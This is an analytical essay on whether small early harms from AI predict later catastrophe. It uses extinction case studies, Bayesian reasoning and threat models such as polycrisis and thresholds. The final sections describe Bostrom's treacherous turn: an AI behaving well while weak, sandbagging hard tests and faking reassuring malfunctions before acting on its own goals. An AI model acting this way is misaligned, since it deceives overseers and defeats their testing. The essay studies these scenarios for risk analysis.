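The second premise fails when a measure limits the damage as well as postponing it. Cappelen and colleagues consider fixing handles to the rock face. Handles would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea even though they raise the height of the fall. OpenAI's decision to cut its models off from the internet during training looks more like a handle than like chalk, because it limits what a misbehaving model can reach.

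They do have a subtler worry, that measures that soften failures may spread out when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average time is still five years, but the average damage is 34 units, because failing three years later adds more damage than failing three years earlier avoids.

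The third premise doesn't apply to a pause, because the climber gets no higher during Anthropic's six-week delay. The work done during a pause may still act as chalk if it gives a company the confidence to train a more powerful system afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues also worry that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which will bring dangerous AI sooner.

The argument also compares only first failures, and they discuss an example in which this gives the wrong answer. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save the village. They reply that the future of AI is less certain than in this example. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.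 With these figures, letting the village die would save more lives on average if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than about 6.7 percentage points.

That reply relies on the same process as the correction view, in which a small disaster makes people prevent a larger one. The two sides agree that an early, small failure is better than a late, large one, but disagree about what people do after the small one. For example, later aircraft are safer if investigators find the fatigue in the metal, but if they repair only the damage they can see, the aircraft flies until the next crack gives way, perhaps with more passengers on board.

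### When the small harms are the catastrophe

So far, this report has treated a small harm as a sign of a larger event, which people might or might not prevent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that there may be no such event. She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an AI catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that writers usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass critical thresholds.

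A repair crew shows how a threshold can work. Suppose a town's plumbers can mend ten leaks a week. If nine new leaks appear each week, they mend them all. If eleven appear, the backlog grows by one a week, and after a year 52 leaks are running at once, although no leak is bigger than before. Someone who watched only for a burst main would miss the growing backlog.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explains how AI might cause a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. His model rests on three claims: AI will cause harm in several distinct ways, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms he considers include cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

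The interaction matters most for the correction view, because Bales thinks some of these harms would damage society's ability to correct the others. He describes four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain, leaving health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could use private hospitals and gated communities to escape the damage, and so lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what has gone wrong. In the town, this would be like leaks flooding the plumbers' workshop, so that they can mend only eight a week instead of ten.

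Bales assumes that no AI agent has insatiable goals, that no single actor dominates the world at first, and that change is slow enough for people to keep up with. A polycrisis therefore doesn't require a newcomer with open-ended demand, or even one to blame for all the harms. He sees three ways it could end. A few people or countries could gain lasting, extreme power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody steers society any more. Or AI agents could seize control, which would take less skill and ambition in a society that had already given them much of its power and could no longer organise resistance.

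If this is right, two premises of the early-harm argument are unnecessary. The small harms needn't come from any AI system's goals, and no system needs to become more harmful than it already is. Widespread use could be enough. But people would also learn less from the early harms about what is coming, since a single cyberattack doesn't show how close a society is to being unable to cope.

Bales doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He compares his method to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail, and he deliberately sets aside most of the ways AI could help, such as strengthening cyber defences or making governments more capable. He also grants in a note that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms too. If society added safeguards whenever uncorrected harms built up, it could soon be correcting harms faster than they appeared.

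## What happened to other species after the first human harms

The gorilla comparison assumes that human harm to other species began small and became much larger as humans grew stronger. Fossils, hunting records and wildlife counts show roughly this pattern for mammals as a whole, but many of the species that died out had little or no early period of mild harm.

### Losses that rose over two million years

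Only two or three elephant species are alive today, depending on how biologists count the African ones, but their order, the proboscideans, once included mammoths, mastodons and many others. In *Trait-mediated speciation and human-driven extinctions in proboscideans*, Hauffe, Cantalapiedra and Silvestro (2024) analysed 2,118 fossil finds from 175 proboscidean species.

Fossils rarely include the last member of a species, so Hauffe and colleagues had to estimate when each species began and ended. They also estimated its extinction rate, the expected number of extinctions per species per million years. They used a neural network to relate this rate to the animals' teeth and tusks, where they lived, the regional temperature, and whether they shared their range with humans. The researchers could then vary one factor while averaging over the others.

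The extinction rate rose fivefold among species that shared a range with early humans, starting about 1.8 million years ago, and seventeenfold among those that shared one with modern humans. No other factor made as much difference. Jaw and tusk shape accounted for a 3.3-fold difference and geography for a 2.7-fold one, with island species at greater risk. Temperature ranked fourth.

This is about as close as the fossil record comes to the pattern that the early-harm argument describes, but the early increase in extinction risk, though proportionally large, was far too small for the animals to detect. *Gomphotherium angustidens*, one of the safer species in the study, had an extinction rate of about 0.2 per million years, so its chance of dying out in any given thousand years was about 0.02%. A fivefold increase would raise that chance to 0.1%, and a seventeenfold increase would raise it to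 0.34%.

Hauffe and colleagues dated the presence of humans by geological stage, which is crude. For example, they count modern humans as overlapping with American species only from 11,700 years ago, although people arrived earlier. Anything else that changed at the same boundaries could look like an effect of humans. The model included time as a factor to catch such changes, and time had little effect, which is reassuring. But the model had no data on rainfall, the seasons, or competition from other plant-eaters.

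Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) looked for an even earlier effect and for a link with intelligence in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*. They studied 88 species of carnivore that lived in East Africa during the last four million years, of which only nine still live there. Over the same period, the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500. The extinction rate of carnivores heavier than 21 kg rose as hominin brains grew, while the rate for smaller carnivores didn't change.

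The effect seems to begin before the oldest known stone tools, so Faurby and colleagues doubt that it began with hunting. They suspect that early hominins scavenged carcasses or drove carnivores away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches. People in Africa still sometimes take meat from lions. A large carnivore depends on a few hard-won kills, so losing some of them harms it badly. Theft is less of a problem for a small carnivore, because it catches many small animals and eats each one quickly.

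Forest cover also shrank over these four million years, and it fitted the extinctions about as well as brain size did. Since the fossils couldn't separate the two, Faurby and colleagues also compared places. In present-day Africa, large species make up a smaller share of the carnivores where human influence is greater. Using the present-day pattern, the researchers estimated that past changes in climate and forest would have caused almost no change in that share. In North America, which also lost forest but had no hominins during nearly all of this period, the share of large carnivores rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%.

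These comparisons make hominins a plausible cause, but people with rifles and cattle affect lions very differently from hominins with thorny branches. Many other things also probably rose along with brain size over four million years, including hominin numbers and the quality of their tools. The study therefore can't show whether intelligence did the damage, which is the point in dispute between those who attribute human dominance to intelligence and those who attribute it to culture.

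The decline may be partly due to fewer new species appearing. Werdelin and Lewis's *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* (2013) finds that the number of East African carnivore species peaked between 3.6 and 3 million years ago. New species then appeared much less often. Extinctions became only somewhat more common at first, but increased greatly in the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago.

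*Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* gives a similar account of Africa's largest plant-eaters, those of a tonne or more, over 23 million years. It finds that larger species were less likely to die out than smaller ones. The largest plant-eaters declined because they rarely split into new species, and in some groups this became rarer still as Africa dried out. Faith and colleagues (2018) also found no evidence that ancient hominins caused the decline, though Faurby and colleagues dispute their view. So the claim that hominins were already doing serious harm millions of years ago is a reasonable hypothesis, but much less secure than the claim about modern humans.

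### When people reached new continents

From about 125,000 years ago, the pattern becomes much clearer. In *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary*, Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues (2018) sorted land mammals into extinct and surviving species for four periods since then. They did the same for a period about 200 years into the future, assuming that every species now under threat would die out. They measured how much a species' chance of extinction rose with its weight, both in these periods and over the previous 65 million years.

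The mammals that died out were typically between a hundred and a thousand times heavier than those that survived. No earlier period in the 65 million years showed such a strong bias against large animals, and earlier changes in temperature hadn't made large mammals any more likely to die out than small ones. We would expect this bias if people were responsible, because hunters prefer large animals. The bias has weakened more recently, probably because people now also threaten small animals by clearing their habitats and introducing predators.

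The losses also followed human migration. Over roughly the first 100,000 years, the average weight of a mammal species halved in Eurasia and fell to about a tenth in Australia, but hardly changed in the Americas. Then people spread through the Americas, and the average in North America dropped from 98 kg to 7.6 kg.

Giant ground sloths in South America had no period of minor harm from which to learn. Humans became better hunters in Africa, Europe and Asia, thousands of kilometres away, and the early harms fell on animals there. People already had efficient long-range weapons when they reached the sloths.

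If the natives in the early-harm argument wait for a small harm to themselves, they may get no warning, because the newcomer may have become powerful elsewhere. They would do better to find out what it has done to others.

Africa complicates this sequence. Even before 125,000 years ago, its mammals weighed on average about half as much as those of Eurasia or the Americas. Smith and colleagues suggest that hominins had long been removing the largest ones. But the study of plant-eaters indicates that large African species were forming more slowly for other reasons, so hominins may not be fully responsible for the difference.

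### How much of this was climate

Large animals disappeared from the Americas as the last ice age was ending, so it's hard to separate the effects of people from those of a changing climate. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) tested both explanations on mammals worldwide in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. They started with the 6,065 species alive 126,000 years ago, simulated later extinctions with one factor at a time determining the extinction rate, and compared the results with the known losses.

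When the number of people determined the rate, the simulation matched the record with 96% accuracy. When global temperature determined it, accuracy was 64%, hardly better than the 59% with a constant rate. Adding temperature to the number of people didn't improve the match.

The gap is large, but this test would favour any factor that stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply, as human numbers did. A model that included no cause and simply allowed the extinction rate to jump at certain times scored 97.8%. Global temperature may also be a poor guide to local conditions, since a few dry summers in one valley could matter more to the animals there.

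Recent reviews disagree as well. In 2024 the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues reviewed the worldwide evidence and found little support for climate as a major cause, but strong and growing support for human pressure. The archaeologist David Meltzer argued for climate in a 2020 review of North America, where 38 genera of mostly large mammals disappeared. He noted that archaeologists have found signs of hunting for only a few of them. Those who blame humans ask why these animals survived earlier warm periods. Meltzer answered that nobody has shown that the earlier warmings were similar, or that the animals hadn't changed between them. Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that large animals in North America declined as temperatures fell, and found no such link with human population growth.

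Meltzer's point about the missing kill sites is fair, especially since archaeologists could find the moa eggshells that hunters left in New Zealand. But those hunters lived only about 700 years ago, and traces of mammoth hunters from 13,000 years ago are much less likely to survive.

The timing of the extinctions is harder to explain by climate. Andermann and colleagues estimate that extinctions accelerated in Australia between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, in North America between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, and in Madagascar within the last 5,000 years. These periods are far apart, but each came around or after the time people arrived. Climate and hunting may also have worked together, if a changing climate reduced a herd to a size that hunters could wipe out.

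If climate turns out to have killed most of the large American mammals, the early-harm argument will lose its largest example of a disaster that followed human arrival. Island extinctions would still support it, because people often reached islands long after the ice age ended.

### Moa

When people first settled New Zealand in the thirteenth century, it had nine species of moa, flightless birds that stood up to 3.6 metres tall in the largest species. According to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014), people on the South Island began hunting moa after about 1314. The birds had disappeared from the island's lowlands by the end of that century and were probably extinct by 1425. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025) gives a wider range for the extinction, 100 to 300 years after people arrived.

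Very few people lived in New Zealand when the moa were exterminated. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (Holdaway and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the country had no more than 2,000 inhabitants, about one person for every 100 square kilometres, until the moa had gone from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. A study reported in Mongabay's *All of the world’s moas exterminated by just a few thousand people* (2014) found no sign that the moa were declining before people came, although some scientists had thought that volcanoes or a changing environment had already weakened them.

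Hunters could wipe out the moa by killing only a small share of them each year. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues modelled six moa species in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence* and checked the results against fossils. They estimate that people took 4–6% of the birds and 2.5–12% of the eggs each year. In their model, the moa survive only if people leave at least half of the country alone and take no more than 1% of the birds each year. Tomlinson and colleagues consider that much restraint implausible for settlers who relied on wild food.

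Such modest hunting was enough because small yearly losses compound. If hunters take 5% of the birds each year and breeding adds back 2%, the population shrinks by 3% a year, which a hunter would hardly notice from one season to the next. Half of the birds are gone after 23 years, and 99% after 150.

In this example, the hunters take the same share of the birds every year. Their tools don't improve, and they don't come to want more meat. The moa could still die out, because the hunters repeat a small harm faster than the birds can recover from it. This conflicts with premise 3 of the early-harm argument, that a newcomer must become more capable before it can do great harm.

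Some moa had a milder early period than others. Scimex's *Retracing the last places moa lived* reports that the birds probably vanished first from the best lowland habitats, which the settlers also preferred, and declined more slowly at higher altitudes and further inland. But the whole decline probably took only a century or two, so the mild period was short even there.

### Steller's sea cow

Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the dugong, once lived along the Pacific coast from northern Japan to Mexico. By 1741 it was still abundant only around the uninhabited Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. That year Vitus Bering's expedition ran aground there and spent the winter. Georg Steller, the expedition's naturalist, described the animals and reported that their meat was delicious. The fur trade began in earnest in 1743, and by 1768 the sea cows were extinct.

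This resembles the case of the crew in the first section that kills a few birds, likes the taste and plans to come back. For the sea cows around these islands, the mild period lasted about two years. Then many more hunters had a reason to visit, because they could sell the furs of other animals that lived there. They didn't need much better weapons to do more harm.

In *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, Turvey and Risley used hunters' records to estimate how many sea cows the hunters killed. They conclude that hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate and wasted much of the meat. On this account, small bands with simple technology destroyed the population directly because they mistakenly thought the supply would never run out.

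Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016), in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, argue that the sea cow would probably have died out there even if nobody had killed any. The hunters came for sea otters and reported taking 8,226, all but 25 of them by 1753. Otters eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, and kelp was the sea cows' main food. When otters declined around two Aleutian islands in the 1990s, kelp density there fell tenfold within about eight years.

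Estes and colleagues estimated the effect of such a loss of food from data on dugongs that had starved after losing theirs. Their model starts with 1,500 sea cows in 1750, and on average one is still alive in 1768. They accept that people also hunted sea cows, perhaps enough to cause most of the decline. Turvey and Risley think the loss of the otters is unlikely to have contributed. People caused the decline under either explanation, but if Estes and colleagues are right, someone who counted only dead sea cows would have missed the greater danger, the killing of the otters.

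People may have been harming sea cows for much longer on other coasts. Estes and colleagues point out that sea cows disappeared where people lived and remained abundant where people did not, which suggests that people caused the earlier losses. In *Rewriting the history of an extinction*, Crerar and colleagues (2014) report finding sea cow bone from St Lawrence Island in Alaska and ask whether people wiped out another population there.

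Sharko, Boulygina and colleagues (2021), in *Steller’s sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct*, instead trace the decline to before people arrived. They interpret the genome of one animal as showing a population collapse about 400,000 years ago. Campos, Bullen and colleagues (2022), in *Steller’s sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, reply that the animal came from the Commander Islands, which deep water has always separated from other sea cow habitat. The apparent collapse may only show when that small population became isolated. One animal from a remote place is weak evidence about a species that lived all around the North Pacific.

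Fast losses like these were common on islands. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* identifies a worldwide peak in bird extinctions around 1300, when the rate reached about 80 times its natural level. At that time, people were settling New Zealand, Hawaii and other islands in the eastern Pacific, and bringing pigs, dogs and rats. An earlier peak, around 840 BC, followed people's arrival on islands further west. In both cases, great harm began soon after people arrived, without a long period of minor harm first.

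But kiwi, takahē and kākāpō also lived in New Zealand when the settlers came and still exist, although the kākāpō is critically endangered. A fair estimate has to include survivors like these.

### The share of species lost

Andermann and colleagues count 351 mammal species that have died out since 126,000 years ago, 80 of them since 1500. The 351 make up 5.8% of the 6,065 mammal species alive at the start of that period. At the extinction rate they estimate for the start of the period, about 30 species would have died out by now anyway, so all the changes since then account for the loss of about 5.3%. The true number of extinctions is probably higher, because some species must have died out without leaving a fossil that anyone has found.

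This average hides large differences between groups. Andermann and colleagues don't sort the losses by weight, but their figures for different orders of mammals give a rough idea:

| Group | Species 126,000 years ago | Species now | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants and their relatives | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Sloths and anteaters | 34 | 10 | 71% |
| Horses, rhinos and tapirs | 29 | 16 | 45% |
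| Even-toed hoofed mammals and whales | 302 | 232 | 23% |
| Carnivores | 277 | 255 | 8% |
| Primates | 430 | 407 | 5% |
| Rodents | 2,271 | 2,197 | 3% |
| Bats | 1,153 | 1,140 | 1% |

A mammal's order is only a rough guide to its size. The surviving sloths, for example, are small enough to live in trees, while many of the extinct ones were enormous. Using weight itself, Svenning and colleagues report that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed at least a tonne survive, a loss of 81%.

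Large mammals offer hunters more meat, but they breed slowly. A female elephant usually has one calf every four or five years, whereas a mouse can have several litters in a year. If people kill a tenth of the mice in a field, the mice may replace them within weeks, but an elephant herd that loses a tenth of its members to hunters every year can't breed fast enough to replace them.

Estimates of how often great harm followed the arrival of humans can therefore fall almost anywhere between 1% and 88%, depending on which animals are counted. The table also leaves out great harms other than extinction, so a species that has lost nine-tenths of its members counts as a survivor.

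Most species have survived so far, but extinctions have become much more frequent. Andermann and colleagues find four sharp increases in the worldwide rate. The first two overlap with the settlement of Australia and the Americas, and the last came between about 180 and 120 years ago. The present rate is around 1,700 times the rate at the start of the period studied. At that present rate, another 351 species would disappear in about 810 years.

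This is the strongest evidence in the record for the early-harm argument. An observer who noticed the first increase and predicted worse would have been right three more times. The increases also followed the growth of the human population and its spread to new places.

### Animals that lived beside humans for longest

Mammals have lost the smallest share of their species where they have lived with humans and their ancestors for longest, so harm has not simply grown with time. Africa, where that contact has been longest, has lost only 15 of its 1,027 mammal species, or 1.5%, since 126,000 years ago. Eurasia, where hominins have also lived for a very long time, has lost 2.4%. The losses are 5% in South America, 7% in North America, 12% in Australia and 51% in the Caribbean islands.

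Africa's losses also took longer. *Phylogenetic evidence that migratory behavior increases ungulate extinction rates* covers 51 extinct species of hoofed mammal, 29 of which disappeared between about 14,000 and 10,000 years ago. In Africa, this wave of extinctions continued until about 6,000 years ago. Elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes still live in Africa.

The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside hunters who improved slowly. Animals that let hominins come close died before they could have many young, while wary ones passed on their wariness. Moa and ground sloths had no time to evolve this wariness, because the people they met were already skilled hunters. If this is right, early harm protected African species from later harm, though the hunters didn't intend it to.

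Alternatively, Africa's most vulnerable species may have already died out before the count began, leaving only the hardy ones. This would fit the studies of elephant relatives and carnivores. The two explanations can both be partly true, but they have different implications for the early-harm argument. If the survivors adapted, a small early harm can make natives safer, but if the vulnerable species died out earlier, Africa's figure is low only because the count started late.

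Under either explanation, slow learners still seem to be at risk. Elephants had hundreds of thousands of years to become wary of humans, and many had to die before they did. People can learn much faster, even from a single accident report, but they would still have little time to respond to a more capable agent that improves within months.

### Species that gained from humans

Some animals became far more numerous because of humans. Smith and colleagues put the number of domesticated animals at more than 4.5 billion. Together they weigh more than all the wild mammals alive towards the end of the last ice age. If every threatened species dies out, the largest land mammal left in a few hundred years may well be the domestic cow, at about 900 kg. Rats did well too, since they travelled in people's boats and ate people's food.

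Cattle show how hard it is to say whether a species gained from contact with humans. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, once lived across much of Europe and Asia, but people hunted it and took over its grazing land until the last one died in Poland in 1627. Its domesticated descendants now number more than a billion, which makes them among the most successful large mammals ever by population. But they have almost no control over what happens to them, since people decide when they breed and when they die. Russell's gorilla problem is about this lack of control.

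The early-harm argument would have been a poor guide to what happened to the animals that people later domesticated. The first people to hunt aurochs did them a small harm and went on to do more, but some of the hunters' descendants found a reason to keep the animals alive. A newcomer that hunts a species for food may later start breeding it, which changes the kind of harm it does in a way that extinction counts don't measure.

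### Gorillas

Almost no gorilla fossils exist, so nobody knows what ancient hunters did to gorillas. Although the comparison is named after gorillas, we have good evidence of how humans affected them only from the last century or so, long after humans had become the stronger species.

In October 1902 a German officer, Robert von Beringe, shot two large apes on a volcano in east-central Africa. Scientists in Europe hadn't known that gorillas lived there, and they named the mountain gorilla after him. Museum collectors then killed dozens more. One of them, the American taxidermist Carl Akeley, shot several in 1921 and then campaigned to protect the rest. Belgium, which ruled the Congo, created one of Africa's first national parks for them in 1925.

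The park didn't stop poaching or the clearing of forest for farms. By 1981 only about 250 mountain gorillas remained in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Congo meet. Since then, rangers have removed snares and guarded the gorillas, vets have treated the sick and injured, and tourists have paid for much of the work. A census in 2015 and 2016 found 604 in the Virungas. Another in 2018 found 459 in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda, which brought the total to 1,063. The International Union for Conservation of Nature moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018.

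Martha Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that Virunga mountain gorilla groups used to people, which rangers and vets could follow every day, had grown by about 4% a year over several decades. Groups with only ordinary park protection had shrunk slightly, and the extra care seems to explain the difference.

Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Congo, have done much worse. War broke out there in 1996. Armed groups moved into the forests, guns became easy to get, and miners far from any farm ate wild animals. Conservationists put the population at about 17,000 in the mid-1990s and 3,800 in 2016, a fall of 77%. In 2021 they raised the estimate to 6,800 because they had surveyed areas that were previously too dangerous to reach, not because the gorillas were recovering. The new estimate still implies a fall of about 60% since the mid-1990s, though the figure from that time was itself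 uncertain.

Most living gorillas are western lowland gorillas. Researchers estimated that more than 300,000 were alive in the mid-2010s, but that the population was falling by about 2.7% a year because of hunting, disease and forest loss. At that rate it would halve in about 25 years, nearly as fast as the moa population in the example above.

Grauer's gorillas support Russell's comparison most clearly. The miners were not hostile to them, and no gorilla could have anticipated the phones and computers that use the metals. Mountain gorillas also support the part of the comparison about control. They recovered because people decided to guard them, and they could decline again if people stopped paying the rangers, so Russell's remark that gorillas have no future except the one humans allow applies to them too.

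Mountain gorillas complicate the early-harm argument. People were far more capable in 2018 than in 1902 or 1981, yet they did these gorillas less harm. More people wanted the gorillas alive, and those people had the money and laws to restrain anyone who would have killed them. So premise 4, that the newcomer's wants won't change in favour of those already there, was false for this population. But only about one in 300 gorillas is a mountain gorilla, and the premise has been closer to the truth for other gorillas.

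## How much a small early harm, or its absence, should change the estimate

Someone who heard in 1902 that a German officer had shot two mountain gorillas might have predicted that Europeans would wipe the animals out or that they would take only a few museum specimens, since two deaths were consistent with either forecast. To choose between them, an observer would need the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a small early harm comes from newcomers who later prove dangerous with how often it comes from those who don't.

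Suppose that out of 1,000 newcomers, 100 are dangerous, meaning that they will eventually do great harm, and the other 900 will never do more than a little. Before a newcomer has done anything, the probability that it's dangerous is 10%. Now suppose that 90% of the dangerous newcomers do a small harm early on, but so do 60% of the others. That makes 90 dangerous newcomers and 540 others, so once a newcomer has done a small harm, the probability that it's dangerous is 90 in 630, or about 14%.

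If only 10% of the harmless newcomers caused a small harm, that would be 90 newcomers, and the probability would be 50%. The dangerous newcomers behave the same way in both cases, so to tell which figure is right, we also have to know how often harmless newcomers cause a small harm.

The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first case (90% divided by 60%) and 9 in the second. To update an estimate, we multiply the odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 (10%) become 1.5 to 9 (14%) in the first case and 9 to 9 (50%) in the second.

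The same method applies when a newcomer does no early harm. In the first set of figures, 10 dangerous newcomers and 360 harmless ones do none, so the absence of early harm lowers the estimate from 10% to about 3%. But dangerous newcomers may have reasons to avoid early harm. If half of them avoid it, 50 of the 410 newcomers that do no early harm are dangerous, and its absence raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%.

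| Dangerous newcomers that do early harm | Harmless newcomers that do early harm | Estimate after a small harm | Estimate after no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% | 12% |

In the bottom row, a small early harm is mildly reassuring, because newcomers that never go on to cause large harms cause small ones more often than dangerous newcomers do. If a small harm raises the estimate, its absence must lower it at least slightly, and vice versa.

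A more detailed description of the harm often gives a larger likelihood ratio. Coughing up blood helps a doctor tell tuberculosis from a cold much more than a cough alone does. Similarly, a newcomer who breaks something and hides the damage gives more cause for concern than one who only breaks something, because fewer harmless newcomers would hide it.

Counting repeated harms separately can overstate the evidence. Ten independent harms, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 10% to more than 86%. But if ten copies of one program make the same mistake for the same reason, the last nine add almost no evidence, and the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

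### When great harm waits for a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst harm only once an AI is capable enough to win a conflict with humanity. On their view, an estimate of later harms based on early ones would therefore be far too low.

A town behind a four-metre river wall gets a few damp cellars when the water is one, two or three metres deep, but its streets flood when the water reaches 4.1 metres. A resident who looked only at past damage would expect more damp cellars, so the depth of the water is a better warning. If harm from AI works the same way, people should pay more attention to what systems can do and what they try to do than to how much damage they have done.

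Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that AIs might not do anything unambiguously alarming "while they're still dumb enough to be passively safe". They also think that a superintelligence wouldn't make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last second, so any disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People could easily blame such a disaster on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

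Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a cynical prediction, but such a company would be partly right about the evidence, because a terrorist can misuse an AI whether or not it is obedient.

How much people can learn from a harm also depends on whether they can find its cause. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a coolant pipe that tended to leak, and worked out that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't do this when a model misbehaves, and instead retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what produced it. If people don't know the cause, they can't tell whether they have seen an accident that is common in harmless systems or something that harmless systems hardly ever do.

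Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect a sharp threshold between an AI too weak to resist control and one that nobody can stop. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and were replying to critics who say that work like theirs will destroy the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which people can see problems and correct them.

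Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar point with a story about people who enslave young dragons. In the story, it hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because the adults will roast their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

Both sides could be partly right. A river can rise smoothly and still flood a town suddenly when it tops the flood wall, so gradual progress in AI doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which harm increases sharply. But a slow rise gives the town time to study the wall. People can use a slow rise in AI capabilities the same way only if what they learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones.

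### Good behaviour that ends

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, tells a story in which a decline in early accidents doesn't mean that a more capable AI will be safe. AI spreads gradually, with occasional accidents. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at innocent people. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. When they let it out, it destroys them.

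The data in this story are correct, but they measure only harm from mistakes. A better driver makes fewer mistakes, so accidents fall as capability rises. Making fewer mistakes doesn't reduce the harm an AI does because its goals differ from ours, and that harm may not appear until the AI can get away with it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, without warning or provocation, acts on its own values once it is strong enough.

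*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why an agent might change its behaviour without changing its values. An agent gets more by trading and cooperating than by fighting until it is capable enough to take what it wants by force. For example, a merchant who lands on an island with six soldiers pays a fair price for timber because he would lose more in a fight than the timber is worth. After years of honest trade, he returns with 600 soldiers and takes the timber. The islanders had only seen how he behaved when he was too weak to gain by fighting.

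The merchant needn't have planned this, and Bostrom warns against imagining only an AI that lies in wait. He gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable, so it pleases the sponsor more as it gets smarter. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It hid nothing while it was weak, but its good behaviour still didn't predict what it would do later.

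Other versions do involve deceit. An AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that nobody worries about its progress. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals and trust that successor more.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to answer people who would test an AI thoroughly before releasing it. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this answer to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that suffering which seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little to conclude that suffering which seems pointless really is. Bostrom similarly denies that people can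 conclude that an AI which seems benign really is.

Danaher thinks this leads to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. If an AI could be hiding its abilities, perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already dangerous when he wrote in 2015. If that is absurd, we should revise the idea of a treacherous turn and go on trusting careful tests. But if we take the idea seriously, we should be more frightened than Bostrom is and shut down AI research. A reason he gives to lean towards the second conclusion is that people would see an AI only in an artificial test environment, whereas a believer can look for signs of God in the whole of creation.

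Passing tests is evidence that an AI system is safe, but only up to a point. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. Half of these can imitate a safe system perfectly, and the other half fail any given test half the time. If a system passes one test, the probability that it's dangerous falls from 10% to 7.7%. If it passes ten, the probability falls to about 5.3%, and further tests barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining dangerous systems are perfect imitators.

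That point depends on how many dangerous systems can imitate safe ones. Among systems like Watson, the number was surely close to zero, so we don't have to suspect Watson of pretending to be safe. Among systems that can recognise a test and plan around it, the number may be large. Good behaviour should therefore reassure us less as systems become more capable, even though that's when we most want reassurance.

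A planned treacherous turn also requires good timing, and an AI that strikes too early reveals its intentions. Suppose companies have built twenty dangerous systems, and each has a 10% chance of overestimating its strength and acting too soon. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts too soon is about 88%. If all twenty are copies of one model and judge the situation identically, the chance is only 10%.

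### Alarms that come too early

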